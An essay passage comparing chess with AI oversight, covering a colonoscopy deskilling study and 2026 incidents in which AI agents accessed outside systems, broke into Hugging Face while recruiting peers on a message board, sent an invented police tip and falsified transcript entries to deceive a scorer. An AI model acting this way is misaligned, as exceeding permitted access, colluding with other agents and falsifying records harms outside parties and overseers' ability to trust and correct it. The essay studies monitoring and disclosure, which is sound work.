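The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) studied four centres in Poland that introduced an AI detection tool at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined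 whether the doctor used the tool. The study compared the three months before the tool arrived with the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Period | AI help | Examinations | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | No | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After | No | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After | Yes | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

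The doctors' unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower than before.

The study compares doctors' unaided work at two dates but has no group of similar doctors who never had the tool, so other changes at these centres that winter could explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre that the number of examinations had nearly doubled. It rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have found less.

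The last row of the table fits both this objection and deskilling. Detection with AI help was also lower than unaided detection had been before, as it would be if the doctors had become less attentive and the tool made up for part of the loss. The 2.9-point gap between the two later groups is also small enough that it could be due to chance.

Three months is a short time for an expert to lose an ability. If the tool did cause the fall, it seems more likely to have changed doctors' habits than reduced their knowledge. They may, for example, have got used to waiting for the software to mark suspicious spots. The study did not test whether the old rate would return if the tool were permanently removed.

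The doctors still did 47 percent of their examinations without the tool after it arrived. If they really lost skill, regular unaided practice was not enough to prevent it. Chess tournaments provide practice too, but a player whose skill declines also soon loses games and rating points in public. A hospital that wanted to copy this would have to switch the tool off on some days, track each doctor's unaided detection rate, and tell them the result.

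### Records that nobody reads in time

An average tournament game has about 80 single moves, and anyone can replay it in a few minutes. An AI agent's transcript is in some ways a better record, since it often includes written reasoning, but it can take a long time before somebody reads the right part. The table gives three cases from 2026.

| Incident | Date | Who noticed first | Time until the developer knew |
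|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to a real outside system during a test | January | Anthropic | About seven months |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Nine days |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic | 72 days |

OpenAI's response was slower than the nine days in the Hugging Face case suggest. According to OpenAI's technical report, in late May an internal team saw an agent use an improvised message board and reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. After an outage on 4 July, staff took a compromised system offline, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered.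 Testing resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in.

Hugging Face's detection system, which also uses AI, caught the intrusion. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI received another alert about its own systems, which at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July, about eight weeks after the first sign, it connected the alert to the attack.

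People at OpenAI had therefore seen parts of the record without understanding them, whereas in the January case nobody had looked at the record. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but left out a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and it contained a fourth incident.

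Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 77 working years. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four is less reassuring than it sounds. A search that catches only 47 percent of incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. The searchers also knew about these four beforehand, so they may have designed a search especially good at finding them.

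The opposite problem is false alarms. FIDE's online threshold flags about one honest performance in 94,000. At that rate, a test would raise about 5,100 false alarms in 481 million transcripts, compared with four real incidents. But a false alarm about an agent does much less harm than one about a person. A wrongly banned player may lose a career, whereas pausing an agent by mistake wastes some computing time. Developers can therefore act on much weaker evidence than FIDE can, provided that somebody has the authority to stop the run and is willing to use it. OpenAI's staff had enough evidence on 27 June to justify a pause.

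A record is easier to interpret when it covers fewer cases. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, ran one hacking challenge 43 times with Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute reported that in nine of those runs the model's actions went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. At a rate of about one in five, almost any reasonable check will find something. The rate is little evidence about ordinary use, because the institute had removed some of the model's usual safeguards and deliberately allowed internet access.

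The record may also be false. METR found entries that agents had falsified in at least 96 of the transcripts it examined, or about 7 percent. All the cases it found were small and obvious tests. The reasoning METR saw was aimed at deceiving the automatic scorer rather than people, but a person reading the same transcript would be misled too. METR's automated search missed some falsified entries that the investigators found in other ways, and more careful falsification would be harder to spot. The record was also incomplete, as METR estimates that it had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board.

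A chess player cannot change the record of a game undetected, because the opponent writes down the moves too. Hugging Face's log served a similar purpose in July, since it came from outside OpenAI and helped establish whose agents were responsible. Keeping a second record on a system the agents cannot reach would provide much of the same protection, but it would not help people read the records.

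### Misconduct without a reputation to lose

A grandmaster who hides a phone in a toilet risks his title and his income. Igors Rausis and Kirill Shevchenko both lost their titles and years of play. This threat doesn't stop everyone, but it gives every professional a long-term reason not to cheat.

An agent's run ends, and usually nothing follows it. In the July incident, some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Others tried to recruit agents that had little of their budget left. One recruiter pointed out that an agent whose task was already spoiled had no more score to lose. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent soon joined it. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but reasoned that it would help the shared effort and that they should help their peers.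 OpenAI later deactivated the model behind most of the activity. This may protect the public, but it is unlikely to deter the next model the way a ban deters a chess player.

The false police tip was a different kind of failure, because no cheating was involved. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but not sending forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, it sent a form reporting a sighting it had invented. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

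Chess investigators look for someone who gains from the deception, but nobody gained from this tip. The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude ran commands on a server or worked around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the sites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

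In AI oversight, the developer is the party with a reputation to lose. This gives companies a reason to prevent incidents, but also to control what outsiders learn about them. A player accused of cheating cannot choose which of his games FIDE examines, but OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate, agreed to seven questions and could remove non-public information from the report. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. METR stands by its conclusions and describes OpenAI as forthcoming. It also acknowledges that it knew a report like this could discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions.

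Companies disclosed all the incidents described here, some before any outsider had noticed them. But the public cannot tell what share of all incidents companies disclose. An arbiter or a rival can spot suspicious play in a published chess game and report it, whereas outsiders usually see an AI incident only if it affects them, as one did Hugging Face.

### Two readings of chess as a precedent

Garry Kasparov is the best-known advocate of the hopeful reading. In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, he concluded from the amateurs' win in the 2005 freestyle tournament that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse process. In his 2017 book *Deep Thinking*, he argued that people should welcome intelligent machines because handing over more mental work frees them for creative work and larger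 ambitions.

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, recalled predictions that chess would die after Deep Blue's victory, and said the game had never been more popular. He added that people could watch two far stronger programs play each other, but they prefer to watch people.

Chess spectators want to see what a human being can do, and the rules bar engines from play to preserve this. That reason for keeping people in the game doesn't apply to most work. A patient wants the growth in her bowel found and probably doesn't mind whether a person or a machine finds it. Chess is good evidence that people keep enjoying a skill after machines surpass them, and that some can still earn a living from it if an audience will pay to watch, but it is poor evidence that employers will keep paying for human work when they only want the result.

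In a February 2026 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, recalled that for a time after Deep Blue, a person checking an engine's moves could beat any person or engine playing alone, but that this period ended. He said software engineering had entered its own "centaur phase", during which demand for engineers might even rise, but warned that the phase could be very brief.

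The freestyle and correspondence results are broadly consistent with this account but do not clearly show when the phase ended. Its length in chess also does not predict its length elsewhere. In Go, AlphaGo first beat a professional in October 2015 and beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017, so any such phase there was probably much shorter.

Kasparov's defenders can reply that chess is a closed game with a fixed goal. In software or medicine, someone has to decide what is worth building or which risks a patient should accept, and people might keep making these decisions long after machines do everything else better. This is a reasonable objection to using chess to forecast jobs, but it is weaker for oversight, because people can choose a goal without knowing whether an agent is pursuing it.

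Both readings measure a person's value by how much she improves the work. By that measure, the human in a modern correspondence team adds almost nothing. She can safely approve every engine move because the engine's only goal is to win the game. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were highly skilled, and a human partner would probably not have improved their hacking. But nobody was in place to stop them, and a person can be useful in that role even when she would make the work slower or worse.
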